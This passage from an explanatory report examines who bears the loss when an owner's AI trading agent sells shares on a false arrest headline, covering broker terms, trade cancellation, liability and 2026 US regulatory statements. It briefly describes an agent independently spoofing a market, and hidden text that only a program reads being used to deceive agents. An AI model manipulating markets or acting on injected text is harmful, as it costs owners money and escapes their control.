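US law voids any clause in which a customer gives up the protection of the securities laws, so a broker can't use these terms to escape a legal duty. For example, Coinbase has registered a separate service, Coinbase Advisor, with the SEC as an investment adviser, so it must act in its clients' interests. According to Finder, Coinbase still tells customers that the service can't "replace your judgment for your trades", but that warning wouldn't necessarily protect Coinbase if the advice broke its duty to a client.

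An owner also has a better claim if the broker's own system caused the loss, for example by selling the shares twice on one order. The agent's record would be important evidence because it would show that the agent sent only one order. But pursuing a $1,000 claim may cost more than it is worth. Robinhood's agreement and Coinbase (2026) both require arbitration, and Coinbase also makes customers give up jury trials and class actions. An owner therefore can't easily share the cost of a case with other customers whose agents sold on the same headline.

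### When a trade is cancelled

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far from the market price at the time, regardless of why anybody traded. That is why NYSE cancelled the Berkshire Hathaway trades at about $185 but not the trades of customers who overpaid after trading resumed.

The agent sold on the false arrest report at $90, about the market price at the time. The buyer did nothing wrong and may since have resold the shares. Cancelling the trade would only move the loss to another person. The owner would have a better chance of having the trade cancelled if the agent had sold when almost no buyers were left, at a price far below the price a moment earlier. Exchanges cancelled many trades of that kind after the flash crash of 2010.

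The owner also cannot escape the sale by arguing that no human agreed to it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. An owner who gave an agent permission to trade will struggle to show that its trades are not attributable to them.

Most US states have a related law that matters more for shopping agents. It lets people undo certain mistakes they make when using a seller's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 into an online shop may be able to cancel the order. It is much less clear that the law helps someone whose agent bought the wrong sneakers, because the agent made the mistake and the shop's program worked correctly. That customer is better off relying on the shop's returns policy.

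Usually nobody can cancel a completed transaction on a blockchain. In April, Coinbase added a warning for Connecticut customers that crypto transactions are irreversible and that the government does not insure the currency, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Moonwell's oracle error was as obvious as the false Berkshire price, but the bots that exploited it kept their profit.

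An owner can still ask the recipient to return the money, or sue if the recipient can be identified. Eisenberg returned part of what he took from Mango Markets, but the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens quickly sold them. An agent that can send tokens to strangers therefore needs a much lower limit than one that can only sell shares.

### The developer and the publisher

An owner might argue that the agent was defective. This argument is strongest if the agent misread an accurate report, for instance by mistaking a former chief executive for the current one. It is much weaker if the agent correctly read a false report, because the agent then did what the owner had asked. The developer could reply that the owner chose to let the agent trade without confirmation from a second source.

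It may also be unclear which company is the developer. In its employee agreement, Robinhood calls its ready-made agent a "first-party experience" and says it provides the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. Anthropic supplied the language model during the test, and Robinhood disclaims responsibility for what the model writes. Robinhood can blame the model if the agent sells because the model misread a headline, but that defence is much weaker if the agent sells because a Robinhood tool returned an old headline as new. An owner therefore needs a record of the final order and of what each tool returned.

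A news publisher that made an honest mistake is even less likely to pay. US courts have generally been reluctant to make publishers compensate every reader who trades on an error, since one false headline could bring claims from thousands of strangers. A paid data supplier has a contract with the owner, but such contracts usually limit the supplier's liability. Before paying for a feed, the owner should check whether the supplier promises anything about accuracy or delays, and what it will pay if it breaks that promise.

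### The person who invented the report

A hoaxer who invents an arrest to profit from the falling share price violates SEC Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false statements about important facts in connection with trading in securities. To prove fraud, the SEC has to show that the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Someone who repeats a false headline in good faith, as many people did with the tariff story of April 2025, has not committed fraud.

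It should make little difference that a program read the false report first, because the hoaxer still made a false statement that cost the agent's owner money. On this point, the case against a hoaxer is stronger than the wire fraud case against Eisenberg, which failed partly because he had made no false statement.

Text that only a program can read, such as the hidden words in Rizvani and colleagues' experiment, is a harder case. A defendant could argue that no person was deceived. The SEC could answer that the defendant deceived the owner through the agent, and that hiding the words showed intent to deceive. The SEC's argument seems more convincing, but an owner would be unwise to count on it.

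Even an owner with a clear case may not recover the loss. The hoaxer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and the owner has to show that the false report caused the loss. For example, when the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked AP's account, an owner whose agent sold during those three minutes had little prospect of collecting from the hackers.

#### When the owner's own agent breaks the law

An agent can also manipulate a market by itself. For example, it might repeatedly place large buy orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them. Other traders may take these orders as a sign of demand and push up the price. If a person did this deliberately, it would be spoofing, which is illegal.

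Robinhood's employee agreement makes the tester fully responsible for such trading "regardless of whether you intended it". LexBlog's legal commentary *Agents at the Gate* (2026) suggests that a customer who assumes "all risk" under the customer terms is likewise responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent.

A contract can settle whether the customer or the broker pays a bill, but to convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor still has to prove every element of the offence, which for fraud includes intent. Joseph A. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, argues that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. If an agent develops a manipulative strategy that nobody designed, there may be no such person. The owner's position becomes much worse if the broker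 has warned them, because they are then deciding to let the agent continue.

### What firms have to do

Regulators already require trading controls, but most of these duties fall on firms:

| Rules | Who has to comply | Whether they reach a customer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with access to an exchange | Indirectly, because the broker has to check the agent's orders |
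| EU technical standards on algorithmic trading | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Not directly, if the owner is a private customer |
| India's 2025 framework for retail algorithms | Brokers, exchanges, sellers of algorithms and some customers | Yes, if the agent sends orders above a set rate |

Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, requires a broker to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors, whether the orders are its customers' or its own. These checks would stop an agent from selling a million shares by mistake, but not from selling 100 shares at the market price because of the false arrest report. That order looks normal, and the rule does not require the broker to ask why the agent is selling.

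The EU standards go further for professional firms, which have to test their algorithms, limit their orders and be able to cancel all their orders at once. A private customer with one account is not an investment firm, so the standards don't require the customer to test an agent. The customer's broker has its own duties, but they too concern faulty orders and disorderly markets, not whether the news is true.

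India's framework is the only one of the three written with retail customers in mind. Customers who write their own trading programs must register them with the exchange, through their broker, if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second. This limit is designed to catch fast programs. An agent that sells shares once after an arrest stays far below it, even though the danger is that this one order could be badly chosen.

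A firm may lack a control that it is required to have. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey covers banks' AI models in general, so it doesn't show how many brokers could stop a customer's trading agent.

### What US regulators and legislators said in 2026

In the FINRA post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert included programs that analyse markets and place trades among the agents that brokers were beginning to explore. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates the post to 27 January. Ruppert wrote that the post created no new rules and that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. But he was describing firms' own use of agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that Robinhood did not open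 its accounts to customers' agents until 27 May.

Financial firms wanted clearer expectations from regulators. At a March roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, some participants asked for updated guidance on keeping humans in the loop when firms use agents (FSOC, 2026). Many also asked regulators to avoid prescriptive rules. These requests are hard to satisfy together, because guidance on exactly when a person must approve a trade would be fairly prescriptive.

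SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He acknowledged that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopted the same tools, but said the SEC would not dictate which models they use. He was giving his own views and did not announce a rule.

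His principle is easiest to apply when a broker builds and supplies the agent. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) points out that it is much harder to apply when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them. Robinhood can argue that the customer deployed the tool, while the customer can argue that Robinhood built and advertised the connection. Robinhood's argument is weaker at least for the ready-made agent it released in September.

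Foster and Sherman (2026) put this problem to Atkins in a letter of 23 June, which five other House Democrats also signed. They asked 13 questions, including:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent releases the broker from any of its duties, such as supervision and acting in the customer's best interest;
- what liability the developer has, and when it must register as a broker or adviser;
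- whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on positions and order size, approval of trades, or a process for customer disputes;
- whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents act on outdated or manipulated information, prompt injection or social-media rumours;
- whether Congress needs to pass a new law.

The first question matters most to the owner who lost $1,000. If the broker keeps all its duties, the owner could argue that it should have supervised the agent or set a cap. If connecting an outside agent removes some of those duties, the owner can rely only on the terms. The letter also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, never adopted, on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software. Such a rule could help if an agent favoured investments that earned its supplier more money. It would do little about false headlines, which mislead an agent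 whether or not its supplier has a conflict of interest.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, elmerdata.ai, a personal blog, reported finding no public reply. The SEC could have answered privately, and it had no obligation to answer the letter.

National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that in the 2027 fiscal year, SEC examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI complies with their existing duties and matches what they tell investors. For example, examiners could test a broker's advertised claim that customers approve each trade by default. The SEC announced these priorities in October. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, the director of the SEC's investment management division had told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and warned that guidance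 might be "too limited and too late".

Neither the Bank of England's 2026 warnings nor the EU markets regulator's briefing on algorithms gave retail customers a new way to recover money after an agent acted on false news. The warnings were about volatile markets and disappearing liquidity, and the briefing was for professional firms.
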